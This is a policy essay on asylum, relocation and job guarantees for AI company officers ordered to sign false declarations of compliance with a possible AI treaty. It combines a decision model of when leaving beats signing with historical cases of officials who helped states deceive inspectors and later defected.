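# Asylum, relocation and jobs for AI company officers who refuse to sign false treaty declarations

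## The officer told to sign a false declaration, and what an exit guarantee is

An exit guarantee is an advance promise of admission, protection and a livelihood in another country for people whose own government may order them to lie. The idea comes up in discussions of a possible treaty on artificial intelligence, which might require named people at AI companies to sign statements that their company is complying with the treaty. A government that wanted to cheat would then need those people to sign false statements. Whether they could refuse would depend a good deal on what would happen to them and their families soon afterwards.

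Suppose the treaty bans training runs above a certain size, and a compliance officer at a large AI developer has to certify every quarter that none took place. One quarter, the company spends two months training a model above that size on chips it never declared. The government knows about the run, and the officer has seen the logs. On a Monday, two officials come to the office and say that the certificate is due on Friday, that the matter concerns national security, and that they expect the officer to sign as usual. They make no threats, but they ask after the officer's daughter, who has just started university.

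No treaty exists that limits AI training and requires company officers to vouch for compliance. At a summit in September 2026, the United States and China agreed on a channel for handling AI incidents and a dialogue in November. The summit produced no major breakthroughs, according to ABC News's *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026). The two countries planned to use the dialogue to share testing methods and create a direct alert line for serious incidents, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). These plans fall far short of limits on training. The mechanisms available for checking such limits vary in maturity and need more research and testing, according to *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026).

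Draft treaties do exist, though. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) sets out a full text for a coalition led by the United States and China. It bans training runs that use more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations (FLOP) in total, and requires approval and monitoring for runs between 10²² and 10²⁴. Training the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 took roughly 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP, so an illegal run in the officer's logs need not be unusually large.

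### What the signature is for

A declaration is a self-report. Under the draft by Scher and colleagues, the operator of a monitored data centre may have to declare what its chips have been used for, and a technical body called the CTB can arrange to rerun declared workloads to check the declaration's accuracy. The CTB is a verification body, an international organisation that receives such reports and checks compliance. Harack, Trager and colleagues explain in *Verification for International AI Governance* that treaties rely on declarations because inspectors no longer have to reconstruct everything a country is doing when a single discrepancy with the declaration is enough to show a breach.

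A personal attestation is a statement of compliance that one identified officer signs and answers for personally. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) contains the closest AI proposal, which covers banned research, a broader category than training runs. High-risk organisations would periodically submit attestations from several independent employees, say five or more from different divisions, that no banned research is under way or planned. The proposal is modelled on the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, the American law of 2002 that makes chief executives and finance chiefs certify their company's financial reports each quarter, with criminal penalties for false statements. Scher thinks the scheme would be cheap but ineffective against a highly competent adversary.

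If officers sign whether or not their company has cheated, an inspector learns nothing from a signed form. An exit guarantee is meant to make officers at a cheating company more likely to refuse. Suppose each of five signatories at such a company would refuse with probability *r*, independently of the others. The chance that at least one refuses is 1 − (1 − *r*)⁵, which is about 10% when *r* is 2% and about 67% when *r* is 20%. These numbers are only illustrative, and assuming independence is generous because a government could pressure all five into signing at once.

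### Why the threat of punishment abroad is weak

The threat of punishment can't replace an exit guarantee. It helps keep American executives honest under Sarbanes-Oxley because the government that demands the truth also runs the courts and prisons. The officer's home state, meaning the government that wants the false signature, runs the courts that would have to punish the officer for signing.

A foreign government can still threaten to prosecute anyone who signs a false declaration. But the threat works only if someone can discover the hidden run, prove that the officer knew about it, and arrest the officer, whose own country has no intention of handing them over. The home state can act against the officer's job, passport and family within days. The foreign threat may even backfire, because an officer who has already signed and faces prison abroad for it has a good reason never to leave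 and tell anyone.

Harack and colleagues reach a similar view of the home state's power over its staff from the inspectors' perspective. A government can give foreign inspectors detailed information about how it manages its AI personnel, then influence the same people through loyalty tests, private intimidation, and threats to them or their loved ones. Inspectors have almost no way to rule this out, even if a treaty obliges staff to tell the truth, because a state has too many ways to pressure its own citizens. Harack and colleagues therefore assume that whistleblower schemes, in which employees report violations, can help in relatively open settings, such as academic research in open societies, but cannot be relied on for militaries or secret government projects.

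The officer's hidden run is a secret government project, or nearly one, so this objection is serious for any scheme that depends on people speaking up while they remain at home. It is weaker against a scheme that gets them out, because that scheme could work even if the home state is as powerful inside its borders as the objection claims. But the scheme would still have to get people across the border, which may be no easier.

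### The four courses open to the officer

If the officer signs, they keep their job and the run stays hidden. The signed declaration is a compelled false attestation, meaning a statement that the officer knows is untrue but signs because their government demands it. Signing also gives the government leverage over the officer, because if the run is ever discovered, the government can present the signature as a fraud the officer committed alone.

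The officer can refuse to sign and stay in the country. The verification body then finds the signature missing, which is what the treaty's designers would want, but the officer faces the home state alone and may face dismissal or worse. The refusal may not achieve much, because the ministry can announce that the officer has fallen ill and appoint a deputy who will sign.

The officer can refuse and leave. But refusing even a day before departure gives officials time to stop the officer from leaving, so the officer probably has to go abroad first and send the refusal from there.

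Or they can sign now, leave later and repudiate, which means declaring from safety that the attestation was false and compelled. This gives them time to wait for a conference or a family holiday, and the home state has less reason to watch someone who has just obeyed. But until they repudiate, the false statement stands, other governments rely on it, and the company goes on developing the model. The officer will also have lied to the verification body, perhaps for several quarters running. A guarantee that covered only people who had never signed would exclude them, and so remove the only option for an officer who could not get out by Friday.

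### The parts of an exit guarantee

Admission is the part people usually mean by "asylum". A host state commits to letting the officer enter and remain. Transit, or getting there, requires a valid travel document, a route, and somewhere to wait if the officer can't travel straight through. Governments can make transit very hard, and China already restricts foreign travel by some of its AI specialists.

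The guarantee also has to cover the family, because the home state could put pressure on the officer by threatening any relative who stays behind. Income means paid work, or financial support for as long as the officer cannot find work. Safety means protection from the home state's agents and from forced return, and in serious cases a new identity.

Money cannot make up for a missing part of an exit guarantee. Doubling the salary does nothing for an officer whose passport is in a ministry safe, and even a perfect escape route is of little use to one whose daughter cannot take it. A guarantee is fragile because one missing part can defeat it, which is one reason to be wary of proposals that name the guarantee without setting out its parts.

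Timing is the other difficulty, because the officer in the example has four days. Officers can't be expected to put their families on a plane on a promise that some office will consider their case sympathetically after they arrive. The guarantee has to exist, and the officer has to know about it and believe it, before the officials call. Scher recommends teaching researchers about the rules and channels for whistleblowers, partly because this would strengthen attestations. But a government that plans to cheat is unlikely to welcome training that tells its officers how to emigrate.

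### Asylum in proposals for AI treaties

Early lists of protections assumed that the person would not relocate. In *Verification methods for international AI agreements*, Wasil, Reed and colleagues (2024) proposed financial rewards, anonymous channels, legal support and job protection for whistleblowers, along with cross-border cooperation to protect them. They also warned that a determined state might physically or digitally block employees from contacting the verifier. Job protection is also weak in the officer's case because it needs a government willing to enforce it.

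Asylum appears a few months later in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024), which catalogues dozens of ways to check compliance. Its entry on whistleblower programmes describes people who report violations as "protected, e.g., with asylum guarantees", and calls for reporting channels that can withstand intense state surveillance. Scher and Thiergart rate such programmes as highly feasible and estimate that they would take less than a year to design and implement.

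The "high" rating means only that Scher and Thiergart know of no major technological hurdle. For most mechanisms, their time estimates consist mainly of technical research and development, and a whistleblower programme scores well largely because it needs very little of that. The estimates also assume political will on the scale of the American response to the attacks of 11 September 2001, which Scher and Thiergart themselves call very optimistic, and they have low confidence in most of the figures. Neither the rating nor the estimates cover whether a parliament would promise residence to foreign AI staff, or whether the staff could reach the airport.

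*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) proposes that the state send relevant employees at regular intervals to a building that the verifier controls. There an employee could look over the employer's declarations and report any that were false, and all visits would be the same length so that nobody stands out. The visits are meant to address the risk that a state might block or alter employees' messages, or retaliate against them. Ordinary encryption does not protect someone who works under a camera or on a computer that the state has compromised. To make employees more willing to report, the paper suggests training, changes in hiring and workplace culture, financial rewards, and asylum or refugee status. Baker, Kulp and colleagues doubt whether all this would be enough if a state made a major effort to keep employees loyal and to compartmentalise the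 work (letting each person know only their own piece of it).

Both doubts apply to the officer too. An offer of asylum won't sway someone who thinks the lie is a patriotic duty. And compartmentalisation lets a government get a sincere signature from an officer who has never seen the logs, instead of coercing one. An exit guarantee doesn't help there, because the officer sees no reason to refuse. The treaty can make it harder to keep signatories ignorant by specifying who must sign. Baker and colleagues list the people likely to know of a violation, including the researchers and engineers who work on the project and the executives who order or coordinate it. Hiding a violation from a head of training would be much harder than hiding it from a compliance lawyer. The group also expects automation to reduce the number of people who know of a violation, which would weaken every scheme of this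 sort.

Later proposals extend the promise to relatives. Harack and colleagues mention permanent sanctuary for a whistleblower and their family in a non-aligned third country, and Scher suggests that guaranteeing the family asylum too may encourage reporting. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues also has an asylum clause.

### Refusing is not the same as reporting

These proposals are about people who report. A whistleblower chooses when to report, and can wait a year for better evidence or a safer route. They may stay anonymous and keep their job, and many of the mechanisms that Baker and colleagues describe are meant to hide who reported.

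The officer who refuses can have none of that. The home government knows whom it asked, so a missing signature identifies them at once, and the treaty's calendar sets the date of the declaration. The government can also take the officer's passport, or find a reason for the daughter to come home, before it asks for the signature.

Refusal is in one respect easier for a treaty to accommodate than whistleblowing, because it reveals less. States fear that a whistleblower will reveal far more than the violation, and Harack and colleagues describe as a theoretical ideal a system in which each employee passes on a single bit of information. Refusing to sign comes very close to this, since it gives the verification body a reason to look harder at one company but reveals nothing about the company's models or code. The advantage shrinks when the officer leaves the country, because they take everything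 they know with them. Harack and colleagues point out that the risk of losing secrets in this way would affect whether states accepted such an arrangement at all.

A missing signature is also ambiguous, because the officer may have refused, resigned or fallen ill, and a deputy can sign instead at the last minute. To recognise a refusal, the verification body would need to know in advance who was due to sign, treat any late substitution as a warning, and be able to speak to the person who dropped out. If that person is still in the home state, they are unlikely to be able to speak freely.

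## When leaving beats signing: the officer's choice worked through

We can roughly estimate how good an exit guarantee would have to be for an officer to accept it. We first consider two of the officer's options, which are to sign and stay in the job or to refuse and leave with their family.

An officer who signs and stays keeps *W*, the value of their present life, including their salary, shares, home, friends and reputation in the field. But somebody may expose the lie years later. If *d* is the chance of punishment and *L* is how bad the punishment would be, the expected penalty is *dL*. The officer also bears *C*, the burden on their conscience of having signed something false. Signing and staying is therefore worth *W* − *dL* − *C*.

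Leaving is a gamble. With probability *q* the officer and the whole family get out, and they then have *A*, the value of life abroad after allowing for everything they left behind. With probability 1 − *q* at least one of them fails to get out, and the officer suffers a loss *H*, which might mean prison, or the end of the daughter's degree. Leaving wins when

*qA* − (1 − *q*)*H* > *W* − *dL* − *C*

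Adding *H* to both sides and collecting the terms in *q* gives *q*(*A* + *H*) > *W* − *dL* − *C* + *H*. So the chance of getting everyone out has to be above a threshold:

*q*\* = (*W* − *dL* − *C* + *H*) / (*A* + *H*)

Subtracting this from 1 gives the largest risk of failure the officer can accept, which is perhaps the more useful form:

1 − *q*\* = (*A* − (*W* − *dL* − *C*)) / (*A* + *H*)

The top of the fraction is how much better off the officer would be abroad than at home after signing falsely, and the bottom is how much better off they would be if the exit works than if it fails. If life abroad would be worse for the officer than signing and staying, the top is negative and no exit is safe enough.

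### What officers earn and what they risk

All the terms measure value to the officer, so dollar figures help estimate only part of *W*. The nearest existing jobs give an idea of the salary. Anthropic advertised for a *Sanctions & Regulatory Compliance Lead*, whose work covers compliance with AI safety rules around the world, at $270,000 to $345,000 a year plus equity. Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI advertised in late 2025 for a head of preparedness, to help reduce harms from its technology, at $555,000 plus equity.

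The equity can be worth far more than the salary. OpenAI's stock-based pay averaged $1.5 million per employee in 2025 (Fortune, 2026). Anthropic's stock market listing in November 2026 was set to make its average employee worth over $40 million (Fore, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO is set to make the average employee worth…*), but a few very large holdings pull that average up. Up to 2,800 of about 5,300 employees hold more than $10 million, according to an estimate cited by Cameron (2026, *The millionaires and billionaires minted by Anthropic's record IPO*), which puts the typical employee near $10 million.

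No host state is likely to match that, but it may not have to. The officer keeps any money they have already moved abroad whether they sign or leave, so only what they would forfeit by leaving matters. That could still be a lot, since IANS's *Anthropic IPO creates over 5,000 of its employees millionaires* (2026) reported that staff other than the founders could sell a limited portion of their shares from the first day, and a home state could freeze the rest. These are all American figures, and an officer elsewhere may have much less money at stake.

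The closest existing precedent for *L* is the penalty in the Sarbanes-Oxley Act. An American executive who certifies a financial report knowing that it breaks the rules faces up to ten years in prison, or up to twenty for doing so wilfully. A treaty could copy those terms. But the officer's own government would be protecting the lie, so *d* would be small, and a 2% chance of a terrible punishment doesn't weigh much against losing a career this month.

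*H* is the hardest term to estimate, and it depends partly on whether the home government lasts. Egorov and Sonin (2011) point out in *Dictators and their Viziers* that only a dictator who survives can carry out punishments. An officer who expects the government to fall within a year has less to fear from a failed exit than one who expects it to last for decades.

### The threshold in numbers

In this illustration, *W* is 100 and *dL* is 5. The first officer dislikes lying but can tolerate it, so *C* is 15. Signing and staying is therefore worth 80.

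| Cost to conscience (*C*) | Life abroad (*A*) | Loss if the exit fails (*H*) | Chance of getting out needed (*q*\*) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 70 | any | no chance is high enough |
| 15 | 95 | 300 | 0.96 |
| 15 | 95 | 50 | 0.90 |
| 40 | 70 | 300 | 0.96 |
| 40 | 70 | 50 | 0.88 |

The first officer would never accept an offer worth 70, even if a host state could fly the family out with no risk. If failure would be a catastrophe (*H* = 300), the officer would accept an offer worth 95 only with at least a 96% chance of success. Nobody can estimate their chances of getting through an airport that precisely, so in practice the officer has to feel almost certain.

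As the exit gets riskier, what a host state must offer officers to persuade them to leave rises too fast to be practical. If the exit works four times in five and *H* is 300, life abroad would have to be worth 175 before the first officer left. At even odds it would have to be worth 460, more than four times as much as the officer's current life, and it is hard to imagine a host state offering a middle-aged compliance officer anything worth that much. A government designing a guarantee should therefore probably focus on raising *q* and lowering *H* before it improves the salary.

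Under the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues, parties would provide safe-conduct travel documents and coordinate secure transit, which should raise *q*. The treaty would also make mistreating a whistleblower a violation, which is meant to lower *H*. This rule could make some governments hesitate even if they are already violating the treaty by hiding an illegal training run, because a compliance officer who vanishes may be much easier to notice than a building full of undeclared chips.

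The last two rows of the table are for an officer with a stronger objection, whose *C* is 40. The first officer rejected an offer of 70, but this one would accept it at about the same odds that the first would need to accept 95. With an offer of 95 and *H* at 50, the second officer would leave if the chance of a safe exit were at least 72%. At that offer, someone with no qualms about signing would do no better than break even, even with a perfectly safe exit. So the guarantee mostly persuades people who already object to signing.

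*An Economic Model of Whistle-Blower Policy* (Kapur, 2009) finds that the best policy for regulators depends on what they think motivates whistleblowers. The best guarantee for officers seems to depend on their motives in a similar way. Even a generous guarantee will go unused if most officers at a cheating company are untroubled by signing a false declaration. If many are troubled, a modest one may be enough, as long as they can leave safely.

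### Signing first and repudiating later

So far *q* has been a single number, but for an officer inside the country it depends heavily on what they do first, because openly refusing to sign alerts the government and signing doesn't.

Suppose an open refusal gives a 30% chance of getting everyone out, and signing and waiting gives a 95% chance. For the first officer, with an offer worth 95 and *H* at 50, refusing openly is worth −6.5, signing and staying is worth 80, and signing, leaving and then repudiating is worth about 88, minus however much the officer minds letting the false statement stand in the meantime. The last value assumes that the guarantee protects the officer from prosecution for having signed.

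Signing also lets the officer postpone leaving. If the daughter's visa falls through or the police turn up at the airport, the officer can go home and try again in spring, which would not be possible after refusing to sign on Friday.

The plan can go wrong in ways that a single calculation doesn't show. In the example, the officer gains only about 8 by leaving, so if waiting troubles them more than that, they are better off staying. People also get used to their situation, and some of the Soviet officials who hid weapons programmes stayed in post for years before they left.

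The officer may also have no reason to repudiate. Once the family is safe, the officer already has *A*, and speaking up brings only trouble. A host state would have to make some benefits depend on the officer telling the verification body what happened, and the home state would then say that the host state had bought the testimony.

### The officer who is already abroad

An officer who is abroad when the demand comes can stay there instead of signing a false declaration. Roselyn Akombe, a member of Kenya's electoral commission, did something similar in October 2017, a week before the rerun of a presidential election. She flew to Dubai on an official trip about ballot printing, stayed in the airport, then flew on to New York and sent her resignation on arrival, according to Thairu's *How IEBC Commissioner Roselyn Akombe Fled Kenya for the United States* (2017). DW's *Kenya election commissioner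 quits ahead of presidential vote* (2017) reported that she said in her statement she did not want to be party to a "mockery to electoral integrity", and that she told the BBC she had feared for her life.

Akombe was unusually well placed to leave. She was a naturalised American citizen on leave from a job at the United Nations, and had reportedly taken a 70% pay cut to join the commission. Two weeks after resigning she was back at the UN, according to Nairobi News' *Runaway Akombe returns to work at UN, but on a condition*. Very few AI officers will have both a second passport and a job to return to.

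Even so, Kenyan officials rang her UN bosses to demand they sack her, and her new contract barred her from talking to the press about the election. That kind of ban would matter less for a treaty, because the officer could speak to inspectors in private. But it suggests that an employer abroad may prefer the officer to keep quiet.

For an officer who is abroad with the whole family, *q* is close to 1 and *H* has almost no effect, so the choice depends on whether *A* is greater than *W* − *dL* − *C*. Money does matter in this case. The first officer would go home and sign if the offer were worth 75 but stay abroad if it were worth 85.

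If the family is still at home, the officer risks never seeing them again. Suppose the offer is worth 95 to the officer, and permanent separation would subtract 100 from that value. The officer can then accept at most a 15% chance that the family never follows. A government can use this risk to deter officers from leaving by keeping their children's passports when it lets them attend conferences.

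### When the state can find another signer

An officer who refuses to sign may suffer badly for it without stopping the false declaration. In February 2025 the US Justice Department ordered prosecutors to drop corruption charges against Eric Adams, the mayor of New York. At least seven quit rather than do it, according to paNOW. Emil Bove, the department's acting second-in-command, then gave the remaining prosecutors in its public integrity section an hour to choose who would file the motion, and Ed Sullivan, a veteran prosecutor, volunteered so that the others would not lose their jobs, as Free Malaysia Today's *US prosecutor agrees to seek dismissal of NYC mayor’s charges* (2025) reported.

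The department filed its motion that night, with Bove among the signatories, according to Michigan Public's *Fallout from Eric Adams case continues at the Justice Department* (2025). Scotten, one of the prosecutors who resigned, had written in his resignation letter that the department would eventually find someone to file: "But it was never going to be me." For someone like him, *C* is no smaller when a colleague will sign anyway. Others will reason that if the lie will be told anyway, they may as well keep their jobs.

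The refusals did have some effect, turning a three-page motion into the department's biggest mass resignation in recent memory. Scotten's letter objected that the department wanted to keep the charges as leverage over the mayor, and in April the judge dismissed the case and barred the government from reviving the charges. It is hard to say whether the letters influenced the judge.

An earlier American case went better for the people who refused. The National Security Agency's warrantless wiretapping programme needed renewal every 45 days, and each renewal called for the attorney general to certify that the programme was lawful, according to Brookings. No law required the certificate, but officials told government investigators that it gave the programme "a sense of legitimacy" (quoted in Emptywheel, 2009). In March 2004 James Comey, the acting attorney general, refused to sign, and the White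 House counsel authorised the programme without him. Comey, his staff and the director of the FBI then threatened to resign and won changes to the programme, according to the ACLU. President Bush ordered the changes the day after a confrontation over the certificate at the attorney general's hospital bed, CBS News reported.

The White House immediately found someone else to sign, but that signature carried less weight than the one it had wanted, and the White House backed down only when several senior officials threatened to resign together. These officials could resign without fearing for their families, and the public could eventually find out why. An officer has much less leverage if the government can hush up the resignation.

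Leaving the country helps the treaty more than refusing to sign does, because the ministry can find someone else to sign overnight but can't undo what a former head of training tells inspectors abroad.

Finding replacements also creates more potential witnesses. Suppose the treaty requires five signatures and the government works down a list of qualified people, each of whom refuses with probability *r*. On average it will meet 5*r*/(1 − *r*) refusals before it has five signatures, which is about 0.1 when *r* is 2% and 1.25 when *r* is 20%. If a guarantee raised *r* by that much, the government would still get its declaration, but there would typically be at least one person who knew it was false and had refused to sign. The government can reduce the number of refusals by asking the most obedient people first.

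### What the state dares to ask

A guarantee might have most of its effect before anyone leaves, by discouraging the home state from asking officers to sign false certificates. Let *G* be what a false certificate is worth to the state, and *K* what the state would lose if a signatory got out and described the hidden run. If *e* is the chance that asking produces such a witness, asking is worthwhile only while *e* is below *G*/(*G* + *K*). If *K* is nine times *G*, the state should stop asking once *e* passes 10%, even though most officers could still be willing to sign.

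Dragu and Lupu, in *Collective Action and Constraints on Repression at the Endgame*, find a similar effect in a model of leaders who want their agents to repress a powerful opposition. If agents expect one another to disobey, the leader can expect disobedience too and is less likely to give the order. A public guarantee could strengthen that expectation, because every officer would know that the others could leave too. The comparison is limited because crushing a mass protest takes thousands of willing people, while a false declaration may take five.

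A government that decides against asking one officer can still look for a safer one. *The Loyalty-Competence Trade-Off in Dictatorships and Outside Options for Subordinates* (Zakharov 2016) sets out a model in which subordinates who lose their posts may find work under the next ruler, and the less competent ones are more loyal. Egorov and Sonin likewise find that weak rulers hire loyal but mediocre subordinates. A job offer abroad would give capable officers another alternative, so a government planning to cheat would have reason to appoint people who could make little use of the offer, such as those who speak only the local language or look after a parent too frail to fly. But if the treaty requires the head of training to sign, the company then has to put a less capable person in charge of the training run it is hiding.

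Publicity can also make leaving harder. If every officer has heard of the guarantee, the security services have too, and they may collect passports a month before each declaration falls due. Even a small drop in the chance of success could change the first officer's decision. With an offer worth 95 and *H* at 300, the officer leaves if that chance is 97% but stays if it is 95%.

### Loyalty, doubt and colleagues

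Loyalty can lower both *C* and *A*. An officer who thinks the hidden run protects the country may feel little guilt about signing, so *C* is near zero. The same officer may also feel like a traitor abroad, which lowers *A*. Shame also lowers *A* if friends and former colleagues hear only the government's account of why the officer left.

The calculation also assumes that the officer knows the declaration is false. Officers may often be unsure. For example, the company may have split the training into two runs, each below the limit, and a ministry lawyer may have written in a memo that they count separately. If the officer is only 60% sure that the statement is false, it seems fair to count only 60% of the guilt and of the expected penalty. For the officer with the strong objection, staying is then worth 73 instead of 55, so an offer of 70 is no longer enough. Even with a perfectly safe exit,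 this officer would have to be more than two-thirds sure before that offer became attractive. A legal memo costs a government almost nothing and might stop more officers from leaving than an exit ban would.

An officer might also sign to protect colleagues. Sullivan filed the Adams motion to protect his, and a government that had read about him could tell the officer that the whole compliance team will be punished if the officer doesn't sign. In every row of the table where leaving is possible, a successful exit leaves the officer only 15 better off than signing. Guilt worth 15 over what happens to the team would cancel that gain, and a guarantee that covers only the officer and their family does nothing to reduce that guilt.

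## Officials who falsified for a state and later left

No officer has yet had to decide whether to sign a false declaration about AI. The closest thing to a test of the reasoning above is the few senior officials who helped their governments deceive international inspectors or regulators and then left the country. The four discussed here all went along with the deception for years before leaving. None had an exit guarantee, so their cases mainly show how people behave without one.

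### What they did for the state

The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention in 1972 and then secretly built a huge germ weapons programme in breach of it. Much of the research took place at Biopreparat, a supposedly civilian agency. Vladimir Pasechnik directed its institute in Leningrad, and Ken Alibek, then called Kanatjan Alibekov, was the agency's second-in-command from 1988.

The convention had no inspectors, so other countries depended heavily on what Moscow told them. At a conference in 1986, member states agreed to exchange information about certain laboratories every year. The first Soviet list, in October 1987, contained five, all under the Ministry of Defence, according to Leitenberg's *Biological Weapons Arms Control* (1996). The network of nominally civilian laboratories became known only in 1989, through a later Soviet submission and what Pasechnik told the British.

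Pasechnik does not seem to have signed any of these declarations. According to Urban's *The Cold War's Deadliest Secret* (1993), he said he learned only after defecting that his work broke a treaty. The claim is convenient for a defector, but it is possible because the programme told its scientists so little. If the convention had required a personal attestation from institute directors, he would at least have had to read the rule.

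Alibek's position was much closer to the AI officer's. His job included preparing for foreign inspections. *Biohazard* (Alibek and Handelman, 1999) describes how a task force with the equivalent of $400,000 drew up blueprints for a fictional biodefence plant, and how staff memorised a manual of answers to inspectors' questions. He also sat on the foreign ministry commission that answered American complaints, and he writes that each answer was "a lie from top to bottom".

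After Pasechnik defected, the American and British ambassadors protested, and Biopreparat drafted most of a reply claiming that the Soviet Union complied with every clause of the convention. The other leaders approved it, but the foreign minister, Eduard Shevardnadze, would not. Alibek's boss, General Kalinin, then announced that the signature of a deputy minister, Viktor Karpov, would do instead. Alibek took the document to Karpov, who read it, said he knew none of it was true, and signed it.

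Shevardnadze's refusal didn't last. According to Alibek, the reply that reached the embassies carried Shevardnadze's signature. Soviet papers published in Hoffman's *Cracking open the Soviet biological weapons system, 1990* (2010) show that the talking points Shevardnadze took to an August 1990 meeting with the American secretary of state included the sentence "We have no biological weapons". The same papers date the ambassadors' protest to 14 May 1990, while Alibek remembered it as late 1989, so his account of who signed what, and when, may not be exact.

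In January 1991 British and American experts visited four Biopreparat sites. Kalinin and another senior manager both said they were too busy to host them, so the job fell to Alibek. He had tried to get out of it and suspected the two managers wanted someone to blame if the visit went badly, but he did it well. The bus driver had instructions not to hurry, the lunches were long, and the hosts warned that anyone who entered certain laboratories would face weeks in quarantine, although Alibek had already had those laboratories disinfected. At one site a British visitor shone a torch on the pitted walls of a test chamber, and the guide said workmen had made the marks with hammers while fitting the door.

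If a treaty lets an AI company choose who signs its declarations, the company might also have a false one signed by whoever it can most easily sacrifice. That could be someone who, like Alibek, is senior enough to be believed but has too little protection to refuse.

Grigory Rodchenkov's work was more like signing a quarterly certificate. From 2005 to 2015 he directed the Moscow laboratory that tested athletes' samples under World Anti-Doping Agency (WADA) accreditation. In the *Affidavit of Dr. Grigory M. Rodchenkov* (2017), he swore that the laboratory tested 18 race walkers in May 2008, found that all 18 had taken the banned hormone EPO, and reported all 18 as negative. For the 2014 Winter Olympics in Sochi, officials collected clean urine from athletes in advance, and the security service stored it in a building next to the laboratory. During the Games, security officers opened the supposedly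 tamper-proof sample bottles so that staff could swap the contents.

Rodchenkov says he acted on the orders of the sports minister and his deputy. He also says that memos about the scheme omitted the names of senior officials so that those officials could deny knowing about it. A personal attestation would identify the officer who signed the lie but not a minister who ordered it.

Hussein Kamel was the most powerful of these officials. He was Saddam Hussein's son-in-law and had run Iraq's weapons industries. After the 1991 Gulf War, Iraq had to declare its banned weapons to a United Nations commission, UNSCOM, and Kamel helped hide them from the commission for about four years.

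### Why they left

When Pasechnik could no longer believe that the Soviet Union was merely keeping up with the Americans, he first tried to move his institute towards medicine, according to The Times' *Vladimir Pasechnik* (2001). The authorities wouldn't let him test a compound developed as a cancer drug, and instead used it to make plague more potent.

Vladimir Pasechnik began planning to defect in 1988 but had never had permission to travel abroad, according to Saxon's *Vladimir Pasechnik, 64, Germ Expert Who Defected* (2001). In 1989 he went to France on a business trip and called the British embassy in Paris. He still seems to have hesitated. The colleague travelling with him reportedly found him on the last morning lying in bed fully dressed, with cigarette ends all over the floor, though he didn't smoke. His wife went to the airport in Moscow to meet him, but he had defected.

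Alibek had approved the trip, and Kalinin promptly denied having heard of it. A minister told Alibek that if Gorbachev wanted someone punished, it would be Alibek. Gorbachev didn't want anyone punished, but an officer has good reason to worry about what will happen to colleagues.

Alibek resigned from Biopreparat after a dispute over a false report. In December 1991 he joined a return visit to American sites, which convinced him that the United States had no germ weapons programme. In a summary attached to the delegation's report, Kalinin and a colleague claimed that the visit had proved the opposite, which Alibek calls the last straw.

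Of everything these four did, this comes closest to refusing to take part in a false statement. But it came after years of hosting, drafting and denying, and he had other reasons to leave. He had already written resignation letters during the failed coup of August 1991, and the Soviet Union had just ceased to exist. Before going to the Americans, he worked for a Kazakh bank in Moscow, where he believed the KGB was listening to his calls. Kazakh officials then offered to make him a general if he would run a new biological directorate, and one of them threatened him when he declined.

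Rodchenkov left because he had lost his protection. On 9 November 2015 a WADA commission named him as the linchpin of Russian doping. Officials forced him to resign, and he moved to Los Angeles with the help of the filmmaker Bryan Fogel, according to The New York Times' *Russian Insider Says State-Run Doping Fueled Olympic Gold*. He left Russia eight days after losing his job. The state had had leverage over him for years. By his account, the authorities dropped a criminal case against him in 2012 so that he could keep working. When a newspaper reported the investigation the next year, he wondered whether the Kremlin would find "a fatal solution to the problem of me".

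Kamel fled to Jordan in August 1995 after a feud with Saddam's son Uday, taking his brother, their wives (both Saddam's daughters) and the children. He seems to have feared for his life, and he hoped to replace Saddam.

Conscience clearly mattered to Pasechnik and probably to Alibek. For Rodchenkov and Kamel, the value of staying (*W* in the earlier calculation) fell so far that almost any life abroad became better than the one at home. If officers use a guarantee only once they are already in danger, it could still produce witnesses, but it wouldn't stop many false signatures.

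### Offers made before anyone left

Nobody is known to have made Pasechnik, Rodchenkov or Kamel an offer in advance. Alibek got one and turned down its first version.

During the American visit he had half-jokingly asked Lisa Bronson, a Defense Department official, whether someone with his experience could find a job there. The following summer he gave Bronson's business card to a Russian businesswoman who lived in New York and asked her to call. He heard back that he would be welcome. In September 1992 he flew to New York, where his friend told him he could work as a paid consultant on biological defence. But the Americans wanted him to stay immediately, and they would try to get his wife and children out later.

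He said that was impossible and went back to Moscow. A few weeks later he took his wife and three children to Kazakhstan, supposedly on holiday, returned with them to Moscow late one evening and flew out of Russia the next morning. He had already been in the United States, with a job and a country willing to take him, but he went back within reach of the KGB because his family wasn't with him. This is only one case, but it supports the earlier guess that better pay can't make up for an offer that leaves out the family.

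The offer also came months after he had resigned, so it can't have caused him to refuse anything. It may have determined where he went and perhaps whether he talked.

The best-known example of an offer made public in advance comes from the Korean War. In April 1953 the American-led United Nations command announced Operation Moolah, which promised $50,000 and asylum to any pilot who delivered a MiG-15, a Soviet-built jet fighter, and another $50,000 to the first who did. The command advertised the offer by leaflet and radio in Russian, Chinese and Korean. No pilot had accepted it by the armistice in July.

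In September a North Korean lieutenant, No Kum-sok, landed his MiG at Kimpo, near Seoul. He said he had never heard of the reward and had wanted to escape for years. His father was dead and his mother had already reached the South. The Americans paid him the $100,000 anyway. He later said the money would have meant little to North Korean pilots, who didn't know what a dollar was worth, and that a good job and a home in North America would have been a better offer.

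No's account mostly suggests that Operation Moolah's offer didn't reach him, rather than that advance offers don't work. AI officers would be easier to reach because they read foreign news and know what a dollar is worth. The operation also offered nothing for relatives left in North Korea, and No, who did defect, had the least to lose in that respect.

| Person | Time involved before leaving or speaking | What set it off | Offer beforehand | Relatives |
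|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pasechnik | About 15 years as director | Disgust with the work, then a trip abroad | None known | Left behind; joined him in stages during the 1990s |
| Alibek | About 17 years, the last four deceiving inspectors | A false report, then surveillance | Yes, after he had resigned | Left with him |
| Rodchenkov | 10 years as director | Public exposure and dismissal | None known | Wife and children stayed in Russia |
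| Kamel | About 4 years hiding weapons from UNSCOM | A family feud | None known | Wife and children left and returned with him |
| Mirzayanov | More than 20 years at a chemical weapons institute | Objection to continued secret work | None known | Stayed with him in Russia |
| No | Not involved in falsifying | A long-held wish to leave | Yes, but he hadn't heard of it | Mother already in South Korea |

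The dates for Pasechnik's family come from *UK poisonings leave Soviet defector’s family in fear* (2018), a report by the news agency AFP.

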